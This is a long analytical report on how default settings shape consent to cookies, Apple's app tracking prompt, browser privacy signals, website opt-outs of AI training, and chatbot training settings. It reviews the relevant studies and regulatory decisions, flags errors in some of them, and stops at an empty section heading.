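Farronato and colleagues built a model of how people choose so that they could compare policies they had not tested. In the model, each person gives every option a value and picks the highest, with some random variation from site to site. Rejecting all cookies has a value of zero, so a positive value for accepting means the person prefers accepting cookies, with whatever convenience they bring, to rejecting them. Hiding an option behind "settings" lowers its value. The value of closing the banner depends partly on what the person thinks closing does, so someone who believes it rejects cookies values it much like rejecting.

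Because the banners were randomly assigned, the researchers could estimate how much people value each option separately from how much an extra click deters them. They estimated the first from choices on the neutral banner and the second from the drop in choices when an option was hidden. Their model sorts people into three types: "acceptors" (45%), who generally want cookies; "rejectors" (18%), who strongly dislike them; and "discerners" (37%), who lean towards accepting but are more willing to customize.

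The researchers then work out how well off each policy leaves people. They predict choices from people's beliefs, but value the outcomes by what the website actually does. Suppose someone who wants to reject cookies closes a banner because she thinks this refuses them, but the site collects them anyway. The model predicts the click from her mistaken belief, but counts the result as unwanted tracking. Extra clicks also count as making the user worse off. In the model, a change in colour or button order can alter what she chooses, but not how much she benefits from the result.

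The researchers use the value of time to convert the model's units into dollars, because the units have no natural meaning. For someone who earns $42 an hour, clicking "settings" on a week's worth of sites takes time worth about $2.60. For acceptors, the same clicks are a loss of 2.9 units, so a unit is worth about 90 cents. Acceptors value accepting cookies at 2.66 units, or roughly $2.40 a week. Nobody in the experiment traded cookies for money, so every dollar figure depends on this conversion.

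The results below are per person per week. The first row shows the usual American arrangement, and the second shows a simplified version of European practice, because national regulators differ on what closing a banner means.

| Policy | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden, closing means accept | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Clear banner, closing means reject | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
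| Clear banner, closing means accept | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| The same, and everyone knows the default | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| Accept on all sites, no banners | $5.81 | $6.94 | $0.37 | $7.01 |
| Reject on all sites, no banners | $4.98 | $4.76 | $5.03 | $5.24 |
| Each person makes one choice for all sites | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

Only the differences between rows are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary, so the rows can't be compared in percentages. Lin's website says browser-level controls, which apply one choice to all sites, improve welfare "150% more" than a ban on manipulative designs. That figure seems to come from comparing $6.63 with $2.65. The gains over the American status quo are $4.60 and $0.62, so browser-level controls are more than seven times as beneficial as the ban. *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and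 Lin, 2024), an early draft, also used percentages, estimating that the best banner would raise welfare by 11% over the most common one while reducing consent by 17%.

### Which default is best

Among policies that show a banner on every site, a clear banner with an "accept" default ranks highest. It beats the same banner with a "reject" default by only 7 cents a week, which is much too small to settle a policy argument.

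The average also combines gains for some users with losses for others. Compared with a "reject" default, an "accept" default benefits acceptors by 26 cents and discerners by 35 cents, but costs rejectors $1.03. The average is slightly positive because rejectors are a minority. Someone who gives unwanted tracking more weight than a missed convenience could reasonably prefer the "reject" default given the same figures.

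Telling people what closing the window does would be worth another 24 cents on average. The researchers calculated this gain only for the "accept" default, so the $2.89 in the table does not show that an "accept" default would still be worth more if everyone understood what closing the window does under both defaults.

The paper also contains an error relevant to this comparison. The results section of the October 2025 draft reports that 52% thought closing the window meant rejecting and 22% thought it meant accepting, but the section that sets out the model reverses these shares. The January 2026 version has the same contradiction.

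The results section is almost certainly right that 52% of people who closed the banner meant to refuse cookies. In ordinary browsing, 14% of people rejected cookies on the neutral banner and 22% closed it. With the 52% figure, about 25% of all people wanted to refuse. If only 22% of those who closed it meant to refuse, the total would be about 19%. The researchers estimate 30%, which is closer to 25%. The January version also describes a "reject" default as matching what most people believe.

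If the mistake is only in the text, it doesn't affect the results. If the researchers also used the reversed shares in their calculations, the model would count too many people who closed the banner as knowing they had accepted, and would understate how often an "accept" default tracks people by mistake. That could change which default comes out 7 cents ahead, but it would not overturn the much larger advantage of making one choice for all sites.

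### One choice in the browser

In the model, letting people choose once, in their browser, is worth $6.63. This is $3.74 more than the best banner would be worth if people had correct beliefs, and $3.98 more than the same banner is worth with their actual beliefs. All three types of people benefit, including discerners, even though they would lose the ability to treat sites differently.

Nearly all of this gain is time saved. The model assigns rejecting a value of zero, so the $4.98 for rejecting everywhere comes entirely from saved time. Accepting all cookies on everyone's behalf also beats every banner on average, though it gives people no choice. These results are stronger evidence that repeated questions waste people's time than that people make better privacy decisions in a browser menu.

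The researchers may have valued participants' time too highly. They converted household income into an hourly wage as if one person had earned it all, which overstates the wage in households with two earners. An hour of leisure may also be worth less than an hour of work. But they left out the annoyance of banners, which would make the cost higher.

In their break-even calculation, one choice for all sites stops being better only if people value their time at less than $3.10 an hour, or if each banner takes less than 0.64 seconds instead of 7.34. Sites that remember earlier answers would also reduce the total time, but that time would have to fall by more than 90% to cancel the advantage. The exact figure of $3.7 is sensitive to such assumptions, but the ranking of the options is fairly robust.

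Participants' preferences matched the ranking. At the end of the study, 62.4% preferred a tool that answered all banners for them, and 13.4% preferred to choose site by site. A follow-up survey in late 2025 included 320 of the original participants, 471 other Americans and 471 Europeans. Of these respondents, 73.3% rated a browser-level choice above their favourite banner, and 95.3% preferred a banner with a visible "reject" button to one without.

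The dollar amounts in the follow-up survey are less reassuring. On average, people would pay $3.37 a month for the browser-level choice, but would want $23.82 a month to go without their preferred option. Farronato and colleagues write that their welfare estimates are closer to what people would pay. This is true of removing obstruction, which is worth about $2.70 a month in the model and $3.99 a month in the survey, measured by what people would pay. But the model's estimated gain from the browser-level choice is nearly $4 a week, or about $17 a month, which is closer to what people would want to be paid. Such a gap between what people would pay and what they would accept is common, and it makes the survey an inconclusive check on the welfare estimates.

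### Do people want what they click?

The welfare estimates assume that choices on a neutral banner reflect what people want, after accounting for mistakes about closing the window. Jin finds the acceptance rate of 61% to 65% surprisingly high given the privacy concerns people report in surveys. She asks whether people accept because they see a benefit or because they fear a site will not work properly if they refuse.

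The participants' explanations support both readings. Of those who accepted, 38.6% mentioned trust in the website, 21.9% convenience and 17.6% making the site work. Farronato and colleagues infer from the answers that people were reasonably well informed, and fewer than 4% were unsure what cookies do. They concede that more information might still change people's choices. The model also doesn't account well for clicks made for convenience, because people may have mainly wanted to remove the banner.

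Another difficulty is that "accept all" covers several kinds of cookies at once. About 3% of people shown the neutral banner opened the settings and accepted only some kinds. Of these, 83% allowed cookies for preferences and functionality, but only 7% allowed those for selecting and delivering ads. These people were unusual in opening the settings, so the percentages may not apply to everyone else. But if many others feel the same way, a large share of "accept all" clicks come from people who want a working website and put up with the advertising.

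This may also help explain why 61% accepted here when Utz and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.1% would actively agree to third-party cookies. The 61% had a single button that covered everything, while the 0.1% would have had to turn on third-party cookies specifically, so neither figure is simply the share of people who want tracking. Jin suggests testing standardized buttons for "essential cookies only" or for rejecting only advertising cookies, which would show how many people still accept everything when they can accept only some cookies.

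GWUSEC's *Cookie Consent Alignment Study* uses a browser extension to check whether people's real consent choices match their privacy preferences.

### People the estimates leave out

If enough people accept tracking, a company can predict a good deal about people with similar tastes or incomes who refuse. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work on these spillovers but leave them out of their study because existing regulation also focuses on individual choices. That explains the study's scope but doesn't indicate how large the harm is.

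Including harm to others could change the results, since just 7 cents' worth would eliminate the small advantage of an "accept" default. A browser-level choice would also increase sharing if the model is right, because acceptors and discerners, who make up 82% of users, would do best to accept everywhere. The time they save might still outweigh the harm, but the model cannot be used to determine this. It also ignores the revenue that websites earn from tracking, some of which pays for free content.

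The study may overestimate how many people accept cookies because of its sample. All 563 participants had joined a panel that pays for research and had installed software that recorded which websites they visited. People who hate being tracked would be unlikely to do either. The participants also knew that researchers were watching, although the analysis excludes a few who said this had influenced their choices.

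Farronato and colleagues respond with the follow-up survey, in which the three groups rated the importance of controlling who sees their data similarly (4.38 out of 5 on average) and had similar preferences between banners. This makes it less likely that the original participants were unusual among panel members, or that Americans and Europeans want very different things. The survey cannot show that panel members resemble everyone else, because all three groups came from Prolific. The Europeans also had to be fluent in English, which made them younger and better educated than average.

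The estimated effects of the designs are more reliable than the acceptance rates, because the researchers assigned the banners at random. Even so, people who care more about privacy might search harder for a hidden "reject" button.

A browser-level choice also needs an interface, and the estimates are based on one that is free of manipulation and that nobody closes without choosing. In an experiment published by the British government, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) found that the design of browser-based cookie settings also affects what people choose. A single menu might therefore give a few browser companies most of the power to influence choices through design. Jin asks whether regulators should set minimum standards for such menus or encourage browsers to compete on them. She also warns that websites might get around a browser-level refusal with new pop-ups or by *fingerprinting*,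 which means recognizing a device from its technical characteristics without using cookies.

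## One choice for many apps or sites: Apple's tracking prompt and browser signals

With cookie banners, people answer much the same question on every site. Apple's tracking rules and browser privacy signals let people make part of this decision on their phone or in their browser, where one setting can cover many companies.

### From a hidden setting to a prompt

Every iPhone has an *advertising identifier*, a number that lets companies recognize the same device in different apps. Before 2021, the iPhone's operating system, iOS, gave apps this number by default (Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024, *ATTention Please! An Investigation of the App Tracking Transparency Permission*). People could turn on a setting that replaced it with a string of zeros, but most did not know the setting existed.

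Apple reversed the default in April 2021 with App Tracking Transparency (ATT). An app now receives zeros in place of the device's advertising identifier unless it asks for permission and the user agrees. The standard prompt asks whether to allow the app "to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". The upper button reads "Ask App Not to Track" and the lower one "Allow".

The prompt is an active choice, since the user has to tap a button to continue. But the underlying default is opt-in, because an app that never asks gets no identifier. Users can also stop all apps from asking, as Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) note in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*. This is the only choice that covers every app, and it can only be used to refuse, so people who want to allow tracking have to do so app by app.

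When someone refuses tracking, iOS blocks apps' access only to the advertising identifier. Apple's rules also forbid apps to track that person by other means, but the phone can't enforce this in the same way. In a study of 114 iPhone users, however, Mohamed and colleagues found a common belief that refusing protects all sensitive data, including email addresses and location.

### The screens that come first

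Apple sets the question and the buttons in its tracking prompt, and developers write a short explanation that appears between them. Developers can also show their own screen first to persuade people to agree. Apple doesn't allow them to reward people for giving permission or withhold features from those who refuse.

Mohamed and colleagues ran a text classifier on the requests of 4,000 apps and found that 59% misled users, offered incentives, used confusing terms or left out the purpose. That figure covers vague wording as well as deception. They also ran apps automatically and found an introductory screen in about 10% (273) of the 2,836 that reached Apple's prompt. Such screens were more common among popular apps. In *Ask App Not to Track* (2021), DeGiulio, Lee and Birrell examined the 200 most popular free apps and found these screens in 23.1% of those that requested tracking.

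DeGiulio and colleagues also tested whether the screens work by having 950 people install a news app on their own iPhones. The app showed each person one of nine versions of the request. About 42% agreed to tracking, whether the developer's sentence stressed its benefits or the drawbacks of refusing. Neither an introductory screen nor a warning that the app might start charging had a significant effect, though the screen seemed to reduce agreement slightly. But with roughly 106 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of five percentage points.

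The stated purpose may have mattered more. Half of the participants agreed to tracking that would give them more relevant articles, while 35.7% agreed to tracking for advertising outside the app. The two requests describe different uses of the data, so this difference isn't a framing effect.

### Why published consent rates differ

Estimates of how many people agree to tracking range from about one in ten to more than four in ten, in large part because they differ in whom they count.

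| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 72.6% before ATT, 17.9% after | Share of US iOS users whom companies can track |
| 11–15% | Opt-in rates reported soon after launch, with no stated denominator |
| 35% in early 2025, 38% in early 2026 | Average opt-in rate across the industry |
| About 42% | Participants in the 2021 news app experiment, all of whom saw a prompt |

The US figures come from *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026). The figures for other markets come from a report on the German competition case by PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade site. An "opt-in rate" usually means the share of people who agree among those who see the prompt, so it excludes people the app never asks.

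Suppose 100 people install a game. Thirty have blocked tracking requests, and ten stop playing before the prompt appears. If 24 of the remaining 60 agree, the opt-in rate is 40%, but the game can track only 24% of the people who installed it. An app can also raise its rate by asking only its most loyal users. Counting people across several apps is also difficult, since someone who allows one app and refuses nine is only partly trackable.

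The drop from 72.6% to 17.9% is nearly twice the effect of the default in the 2002 survey experiment. But it compares figures from different times, and Apple changed the wording and the number of requests along with the default. The 17.9% is also well below the 61% who accepted all cookies on a neutral banner, but Apple's prompt asks only about tracking.

### Apple's prompt for its own advertising

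Apple doesn't show the ATT prompt for its own personalized ads. According to PPC Land, these ads use data from Apple's own services, not the advertising identifier or data from other companies. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, cite the argument that Apple's own tracking may therefore fall outside the company's definition of tracking.

Apple at first turned its own personalized ads on by default. In September 2021 it began asking for consent, with a prompt that uses the term "personalized ads" and describes their benefits. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who points out that the refusal button is at the top of the prompt for other companies and at the bottom of Apple's own.

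In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads* (2024), Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the two prompts on 11,000 iPhone users in the United States and Britain. Each person saw one prompt, chosen at random, naming Apple or another company they had heard of, and said which button they would choose. The table shows the share who said they would agree. The subgroup figures are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

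| Respondents | Apple's own prompt | ATT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25% | 13% |
| Request came from Apple | 27% | 14% |
| Request came from Facebook | 22% | 10% |
| Liked personalized ads | 62% | 32% |
| Did not say they liked them | 14% | 7% |

The wording of the prompt affected consent more than which company was named in it. Even Apple would lose about half of its consents if it used the wording it requires of other companies.

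The 30-point drop among people who like personalized ads is twice the 15.1 points that Baviskar and colleagues report. They got their figure by adding two average effects from a logistic regression, which does not give the difference within the group. Their main conclusion still holds after the correction, and the ATT prompt seems to discourage these people more than the paper suggests.

The prompts also affected what people thought they were agreeing to. The coefficients imply that about 75% of people who saw the ATT prompt wrongly believed that agreeing would give the app their location, compared with about 66% of those who saw Apple's own prompt. The word "track" may add to the confusion, but most of the confusion would remain without it.

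Participants' choices in this survey did not lead to any actual data sharing. The prompts also differed in layout and button order as well as wording, so the 12-point gap cannot be attributed to wording alone. Button order had little effect on people's choices in cookie banners, which makes wording a more likely explanation. Two of the five researchers worked for Meta, which has a large financial interest in the result, though the paper states that Meta did not fund the study.

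It is also debatable how much of the gap is a framing effect. "Track your activity across other companies' apps and websites" describes a different practice from personalizing ads with a company's own data, and if respondents understood this, some had a good reason to answer differently. The experiment measures what would happen if companies swapped prompts, which is not quite the same as the effect of describing one practice in two ways.

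These results can be reconciled with those of DeGiulio and colleagues because the experiments changed different things. The news app experiment changed only the developer's sentence and found no clear framing effect, while Baviskar and colleagues changed the whole prompt and found a large one. A standard prompt may reduce app developers' influence and increase that of the company that writes it.

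### What the competition authorities decided

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, spent four years on the case. According to PPC Land, the authority's preliminary view was that the ATT prompt steered people towards refusing, while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. The authority cited the order of the options, a warning hand symbol, the word "tracking" and the limited space for other companies to explain the benefits. It also objected that app publishers often had to ask twice, once under data protection law and once under Apple's rules. But it accepted that Apple may protect privacy more strictly than the law requires.

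In August 2026 the authority closed the case by making promises from Apple legally binding for seven years. It imposed no fine and did not formally find that Apple had broken the law. The German advertising federation ZAW (2026) nevertheless refers to a "competition-law finding" and sees a basis for damages claims. France had fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, and Italy had fined it €98.6 million that December. Both decisions focused on the burden of asking users twice.

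Apple rejected the German authority's assessment. It told Reuters (*Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*) that the existing prompt was "clear, easy-to-understand and effective", and that German data protection authorities agreed. It accepted the changes so it could keep offering the prompt in Europe. The year before, it had warned that it might have to withdraw the feature from the European Union, according to MacRumors' *Germany Considering Apple's App Tracking Transparency Changes* (2025).

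In September 2026 Apple published the replacement, described in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026). The sample prompt is a request for permission "to link your app activity with data from other companies' apps", with buttons labelled "Allow" and "Reject". A third button can open a page with more information. From iOS 27.2, this will be the only version available in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, and developers elsewhere in the EU can choose it. Apple has four months from receiving the German decision to make the changes in Germany, so the deadline is about the end of 2026.

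Under the German commitments, developers can use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want permission, whereas Apple previously prescribed one or two sentences. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects this change to make prompts longer and more complicated. The Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said that the authority was not aiming for the highest possible consent rates.

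Apps in the EU will also be able to ask again a year after a person agrees or refuses. Apps that already have permission have little reason to ask again, so the new requests will go mainly to people who refused. If 30% of people agree the first time and 10% of the rest agree a year later, 37% will have agreed even though the prompt has not changed.

Researchers could compare consent rates in the five countries getting the new prompt with rates elsewhere, but the wording, layout, amount of explanation and repeated requests will all change at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused any difference. A higher rate also wouldn't show that the new wording is more neutral. A better test would be whether more people understand what the app will do with their data.

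### A signal from the browser

On the web, *Global Privacy Control* (GPC) lets people ask many sites at once not to sell their data or share it for targeted advertising. When someone switches it on, the browser adds a short line to each request it sends for a web page and lets programs on the page read the setting. Sites can still collect data for their own use, so GPC covers less than a "reject all" button.

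iOS can withhold the advertising identifier, but a browser can't check whether a site obeys GPC. The signal therefore depends on the law. By January 2026, twelve US states required businesses that their privacy laws covered to honour opt-out signals of this kind, under conditions that vary: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon and Texas. The European Commission proposed machine-readable consent preferences for browsers and devices in November 2025.

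Another California law, the Opt Me Out Act, requires browser makers to include a setting that sends an opt-out signal. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The setting must be easy to find and use, but the law does not require browsers to turn it on by default.

The welfare gain that Lin and her co-authors estimated for a browser-level choice depends on every user making that choice. If a browser leaves Global Privacy Control (GPC) off and the user never changes the setting, American sites can generally go on selling her data. The setting makes it easier to opt out, but the default still allows the sale.

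If the signal is switched on for everyone, companies can object that users didn't choose it. In 2012, Microsoft decided to switch on Do Not Track, an older signal without comparable legal backing, by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertising groups said that companies need not honour a preference the user had not expressed. Colorado's rules address this objection by barring browsers that come pre-installed on a device from sending the signal by default, but the state treats the decision to install a privacy-focused browser as a choice to opt out.

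### Who opts out of AI training

A platform can also send a signal on behalf of thousands of customers. The computer scientist Marcin Lawenda calls this *delegated consent* in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a study of websites that opt out of AI training. The study covers the content that sites publish, such as articles and shop pages, but not their users' personal data.

EU copyright law lets AI developers copy lawfully accessible web content for data mining unless the rightholder objects. Website owners usually object through *robots.txt*, a file of instructions for programs that collect web pages. The law treats the objection as the rightholder's decision, but the company that runs the website's software often writes the file.

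Lawenda collected these files and other opt-out signals in October 2026 from about 3.4 million websites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German addresses. The list of sites came from Common Crawl, an archive that supplies much of the data for training AI models. He compared each file with the templates of known platforms and looked for identical copies on other sites. He classified an opt-out as a platform default if the file matched a template that included the opt-out unless the owner changed it. In a check of 300 sites, the method's results on whether a site had opted out matched a language model's separate labels for all but one site.

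Only 45,837 sites, about 1.3%, had opted out. The share was highest among Czech sites, at 3.82%. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84% and the Slovak rate would fall from 2.94% to 0.88%.

The evidence indicates that Shoptet preselected the opt-out. Its help pages describe a setting that disallows AI training by default, and a trial shop opened in November 2026 had the same value preselected. Archived copies of files from 25 shops show that the opt-out line appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September, which a single software update explains better than 23 separate decisions.

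Across the platforms in the study, opt-outs appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites when they were on by default, and on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on. Lawenda did not assign sites to platforms at random, and shop owners on one platform may have different preferences than bloggers on another. Still, those preferences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially since the line appeared on so many shops within a few weeks.

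About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carried the opt-out and about 1% explicitly allowed all uses. The rest had no signal, which is harder to interpret. Their owners may have removed the opt-out, which would mean many people were paying attention to the setting. Or the platform may never have applied the default to those shops, in which case the missing opt-out isn't evidence of what their owners wanted.

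A count of signals therefore does not measure how many owners made a decision. One choice by Shoptet produced thousands of opt-outs, some from owners who would have refused anyway and others from owners who may not know the setting exists. A site without a signal may also belong to someone who objects to AI training but has never seen the option. Telling these groups apart would require asking the owners.

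The three-quarters figure also depends on how Lawenda found the sites. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so its lists miss many sites that block its crawler. To measure this gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak register. Platform defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs in this sample, compared with 71% on the Slovak list from Common Crawl. Individual files accounted for 47%, though software had probably generated many of those too.

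Platforms could make the signal better evidence of what owners want by asking them. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, asks the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, so their answers at least record a decision.

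## Chatbot conversations as training data: the settings users are given

Chatbot users face much the same decision about their conversations as website owners face about their pages. Most chatbots have a *training setting*, which controls whether the company may use someone's conversations to train its AI models. The company chooses the default, and it has a strong interest in users allowing training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that AI developers admit to having already collected as much English text from the web as they can. That gives them a reason to turn to their own customers' conversations.

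### How Anthropic changed its default

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used an opt-in default until September 2025. Its privacy policy allowed training on users' conversations only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025 the company announced that it would train on conversations from consumer accounts unless users switched the setting off. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compares the old and new policies and finds that the default changed from opt-in to opt-out.

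Anthropic's announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), describes the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". This is accurate but incomplete, because users could already agree to training under the old policy. The update changed what happened if they left the setting alone.

MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that existing users saw a pop-up titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a toggle labelled "You can help improve Claude". A screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* shows the toggle, small and already on, beside a large black "Accept" button and a faint "Not now". New users made the choice while signing up.

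The pop-up used an opt-out default, because anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the toggle agreed to training. It also resembled an active choice, since people had to answer it to keep using Claude. The "Accept" button covered both the new terms, which users had to accept, and training, which was optional. Someone who wanted to refuse training had to switch off the toggle and then press "Accept", which is counterintuitive.

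Putting the setting on a compulsory screen removed one cause of default effects, since nobody stayed enrolled just because they had never opened the settings menu. People could still overlook the toggle. Refusing took one extra click on the same screen, so Anthropic did not hide the option the way some cookie banners hide "reject".

People who ignored Anthropic's pop-up did not allow training by doing so, although The Decoder writes that anyone who did not opt out by the deadline would be allowing it. Under Anthropic's terms, they had to answer before they could continue using Claude, and the new rules covered only new conversations and old ones that they resumed. The deadline was originally 28 September 2025, but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, according to its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

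### One toggle, two consequences

The toggle also controls how long Anthropic stores the data. If a user allows training, the company keeps new and resumed conversations for up to five years; otherwise, it keeps them for 30 days. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), a comparison of five chatbots, the law professor Theodore Christakis notes that deleting a conversation overrides the five-year period. He adds that some users may not realize their choice about training also determines how long their data is stored.

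A user might be happy to help train a model but object to a five-year record that hackers could steal or a court could demand. She cannot agree to one without the other, so the storage period is part of what she is choosing rather than how the choice is presented. Even if Anthropic published how many people refuse, the figure would combine objections to training with objections to storage.

Anthropic said it wanted the conversations to help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate, so that they flagged fewer harmless conversations. The announcement doesn't mention that the toggle started in the "on" position, and neither reason explains why it did.

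The Decoder argues that the design breaks European law, because a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. But companies can claim legal grounds other than consent. Wheeler points out that Anthropic's new policy refers to a "legitimate interest" in using the data. King and colleagues found that every company in their study that mentioned European data protection law relied on the same ground.

The arrangement has changed little since. Anthropic's settings page used to call the control "Help Improve Claude". According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the label is now "Help Improve our AI models", which describes the company's use of the data a little more clearly. A July 2026 revision of the privacy policy added details about connected apps and identity checks but kept the training choice. Another version took effect on 10 September 2026, and ConductAtlas'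 *Anthropic privacy policy*, which tracks such changes, still lists opting out through the account settings as the step users can take.

### What other companies preselect

Two studies compare the companies systematically. King and colleagues analysed 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Christakis examined the policies, help pages and settings of five chatbots between 1 and 23 February 2026. The table combines their findings, with the row for Claude updated from Anthropic's pages.

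| Chatbot | As of | Default | Where the control is | Cost or limits of opting out | Effect of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Feb 2026 | On | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | No loss of chat history | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Gemini (Google) | Feb 2026 | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Google's activity controls | New chats disappear from the history; Google still stores them for up to 72 hours | Feedback is an exception to the opt-out |
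| Claude (Anthropic) | 2026 | On | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety systems flag | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Grok (xAI) | Feb 2026 | On | Privacy settings on X; separate settings on grok.com | X's terms claim a broad licence to use prompts and outputs | xAI may train on the whole conversation |
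| DeepSeek | Feb 2026 | Unclear | Policy mentions an opt-out but gives no clear path | Not described | Not described |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | May 2025 | On | Opt-out available | Not compared | Not specified |
| Meta AI | May 2025 | On | No clear opt-out | Not applicable | Not specified |
| Nova (Amazon) | May 2025 | Policies do not specify | Not specified | Not applicable | Not specified |

Both studies conclude that every company they examined trains on consumer conversations by default, but their tables show less certainty about two of them. King and colleagues marked Amazon's default as "not specified" and relied on a notice in the chat window that allows the company to use conversations to improve its AI models. Christakis could not establish DeepSeek's default setting. The conclusion holds for the other six companies at the dates shown.

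King and colleagues are also inconsistent about Google. In their text, they group it with Meta as a company without a clear way to opt out, but in their table they list it as having one. Christakis describes a working opt-out for Gemini, which is to turn off "Keep Activity". Doing so also stops Google from saving new chats in the user's history, so the user can't easily return to them later and continue them.

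ChatGPT users can refuse training and keep their chat history. If most users of both chatbots left training on, the ChatGPT figure would be better evidence that people accept training or haven't noticed the setting. Some Gemini users would leave training on to keep their chat history, even if no option were preselected. Comparing the two companies' opt-out rates would therefore not measure a framing effect.

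In May 2025, Meta's policies allowed it to train on posts, photos and captions as well as chatbot conversations, but not on private messages. Its use of European users' posts led to a separate legal dispute. Microsoft's listed sources of training data included its search engine and people's interactions with its ads.

### The same companies use opt-in defaults for businesses

OpenAI doesn't train on organizations' data unless they explicitly opt in. Anthropic's 2025 change also exempted its services for businesses, governments and schools, and software that connects to its models directly. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which ordinary consumers have to ask for the privacy that paying customers get by default.

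Whether training is on by default depends on whether the account falls under business or consumer terms, rather than on payment itself. It is on by default for OpenAI's Plus and Pro subscribers and Anthropic's Pro and Max subscribers, who all pay monthly. An organization can refuse to sign a contract that lets a supplier train on its documents, and it may employ someone to read the contract first. Individual subscribers usually have no bargaining power over the terms and no lawyer to review them.

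Some companies also treat users differently by age. When King and colleagues examined the companies' policies, Google trained on teenagers' conversations only if they opted in, and Microsoft did not train on conversations with signed-in users under 18. Anthropic does not accept users under 18. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon allowed teenagers to open accounts and did not say they treated them differently, so the researchers infer that these companies probably trained on teenagers' conversations by default.

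Several of these companies therefore already use an opt-in default for some customers. This makes it hard to argue that extending it to everyone else would be technically impractical, although the companies would probably collect less data if they did.

### What a thumbs-down can override

Suppose a woman switches off training in ChatGPT, then spends an hour talking to it about a dispute with her employer. One answer gets a date wrong, so she clicks the thumbs-down button. OpenAI may then use the entire conversation for training.

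Christakis says that at least two companies, OpenAI and xAI, let a click like this override the opt-out. Google and Anthropic probably do too. Google promises not to train on the chats of people who have turned off "Keep Activity" unless they submit feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when users click either button, the company stores the whole conversation and may train on it after separating it from their user ID. Wheeler also lists feedback among the exceptions to Claude's opt-out.

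Someone who reports a bad answer presumably expects an employee to look at it. She may not expect the company to train on the other 50 messages in the conversation, particularly if she has already opted out of training. Grok's help page explains the exception, but the screen where users opt out does not. Christakis recommends that companies separate the decision to send feedback from the decision to allow training, so that feedback never overrides an account setting without the user's knowledge.

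Another exception is that if Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to train the models that detect harmful content, even if the user has opted out. Christakis credits Anthropic with being unusually precise about this, but warns that many people assume opting out covers everything.

The exception may be much wider for Grok. X, the social network through which many people use Grok, revised its terms in January 2026 to claim a licence to use people's prompts and the chatbot's answers "for any purpose", including training. Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out. The terms and the setting are compatible if X has the right to train on these conversations but chooses not to when people opt out, but those users would then depend on X continuing to make that choice.

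### What users know and want

No large, representative survey has measured what people believe happens to their chatbot conversations after they send them. Christakis acknowledges this and relies on smaller or less direct studies. In one British study he cites, 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, although he credits the figure to different papers in two footnotes.

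He also cites a January 2024 survey of more than 2,000 American adults by Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy organization. In it, 45% thought that companies running chatbots should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed nearly 4,000 American consumers that year, and 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical topics with a chatbot.

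These answers don't necessarily conflict. A person can want medical advice from a chatbot and object to the company keeping the conversation, just as she can confide in a doctor without wanting the notes shared. But under an opt-out default, the company keeps her conversations unless she finds the setting and changes it.

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. About 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave emails. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health or wellness, 35% about their finances and 27% for mental health support. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private.

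On average, participants in the paper were unwilling to share their search history, emails or access to their devices in return for better services. They were more willing to let a chatbot use past conversations to personalize its answers, averaging 63 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. That result doesn't fit the abstract's statement that participants "uniformly rejected" sharing personal data for better services. People seem more open to the reuse of their conversations when they benefit directly. Training offers them a much vaguer benefit, which they get whether or not their own conversations are used.

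### How much asking for consent mattered

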